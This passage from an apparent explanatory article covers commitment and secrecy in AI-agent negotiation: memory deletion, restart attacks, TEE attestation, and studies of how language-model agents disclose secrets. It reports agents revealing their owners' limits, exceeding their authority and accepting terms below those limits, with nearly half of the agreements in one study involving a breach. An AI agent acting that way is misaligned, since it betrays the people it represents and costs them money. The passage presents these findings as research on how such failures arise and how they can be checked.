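But a player can also use forgetting to hold out for a better deal. In another example, a buyer values a rug at $12,000 and the seller values it at $2,000. The buyer makes itself forget how long they have been haggling, so waiting can't make it raise its offer. The seller gives in at $4,000, and the buyer gets $8,000 of the $10,000 gain from trade.

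The two proposals supply different parts of what conditional disclosure requires.

| Requirement | NDAI | Conditional recall |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosed type is true | Assumed | The buyer inspects the information |
| Only a committed player learns it | Yes, because the buyer receives the idea only on payment | No, but a buyer that rejects it must forget it |
| Devices carry out the agreed action | Yes, for payment and release | Needs a separate device, such as a third party that holds the money |
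| Devices punish a refusal | Only by not trading | Not included |
| Nobody misuses the information later | Only if there is no deal | Yes, if the player forgets every copy |

### What a restart can reveal

Making an agent forget a secret protects it only if the secret hasn't already leaked some other way, and even a "no deal" reveals information. Suppose a buyer's agent accepts only ideas worth at least 0.5. If it rejects one, its owner learns that the idea is worth less than that. If the owner could restart the same negotiation with a new cut-off each time, ten runs would locate the value to within a thousandth. The idea itself would stay secret, but when the secret is a valuation, this amounts to full disclosure.

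Restarts also undo agreements that rely on chance, such as the trade policy that keeps eager players honest by cancelling one in six small-gain trades. A buyer could rerun the program until the trade went through.

Asad and colleagues note that a hypervisor can pause, copy and move a virtual machine. The parties can limit the damage from such actions by supplying their private data only once and by having the payment system accept only one result per negotiation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes BlockA2A, a design that could support this because it combines attestation with a shared ledger of the agents' actions.

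### Do language-model agents trust the hardware?

A language model can learn where it is running only from its prompt or its tools. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how this affects what agents disclose. Ten models each played a seller's agent asked for the technical details of an invention. They ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four prompt versions, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

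| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The prompt said that it was not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| The prompt said that it was in a TEE | 0.45 |
| The same claim, and a tool confirmed it | 0.47 |
| The same claim, but the tool's check failed | 0.09 |

So an unsupported claim was enough to make the agents more open. Confirmation by the tool added little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.75 to 0.22. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

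That conclusion is somewhat too harsh. The third prompt adds not only the result of the check to the second, but also a tool and an instruction to use it. The third and fourth prompts are identical except for the tool's answer, and all ten models disclosed more after a pass than after a failure. So the models respond to the evidence, but not by the right amount. In the NDAI model, a seller should disclose everything when the environment is secure and nothing otherwise, but GPT-5.2 scored 0.44 even after a failed check.

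The agents weren't really in a TEE, and each sent only one reply. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, agents that could negotiate in NDAI-style secrecy while playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents that couldn't. One remedy would be to have ordinary code run the security check and give the agent the secret only if the check passes. The agent would still have to be willing to use the secret.

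### Do agents keep their owner's limit secret?

SovereignNegotiation-Bench tests whether agents reveal the worst terms their owner would accept, which correspond to a player's type in the trade example. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) ran 17 models whose parameters anyone can download through 1,435 negotiations each. The other side followed a fixed script. If an agent revealed its owner's limit, the other side offered exactly that and refused to improve the offer.

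In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165 but said the customer would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. They agreed on $145.

Depending on the model, agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they accepted terms worse than it. Liu counted a negotiation as faithful if the agent reached the right outcome without exceeding its authority, accepting terms below the limit, or disclosing a secret. The models were faithful in 6% to 75% of negotiations, while a simple rule-based agent was faithful in 92%. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach.

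The rule-based agent normally captured 70% of the available gain, but adding one sentence that revealed its limit reduced this to zero. The script makes this a worst case, since real opponents often fail to exploit what they learn. Liu also didn't test the leading proprietary models, so the success rates may understate what the best agents can do.

Secure hardware wouldn't prevent these leaks. The agent reveals the limit in a message it is allowed to send, and the other side's agent can use that limit to set the price even if both are inside a TEE. On one model, a code check on binding steps removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, but disclosures continued because the check didn't inspect messages. Owners may not notice the damage. Liu cites field trials by Anthropic in which agents traded for its employees. Better models got better prices, but the employees didn't notice the difference.

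### Checking a claimed commitment

Someone who receives an offer from an agent that claims to have bound itself can ask these questions:

1. **What does the attestation cover?** The fingerprint should include the model, its instructions and the code that carries out the agreement. The report should also come from the machine at the other end of the connection, with current security updates and a host that has no stake in the deal.
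2. **Which promises can the program keep by itself?** It can release a payment or delete a file. A promise about what its owner will do next week needs a contract or some other means of enforcement.
3. **What can the agent still leak?** Its messages, its offers and even its refusals can reveal its type. A test with an opponent that exploits every disclosure will show how much this costs.
4. **Who can stop, restart or copy it?** If the owner can, threats that are costly to carry out are doubtful, and so is any policy that relies on a single random draw.
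5. **Does anyone check the stated type?** A TEE can prove which valuation an agent received, but not that its owner entered the true one. Without outside evidence, the policy must still pass the IC test.
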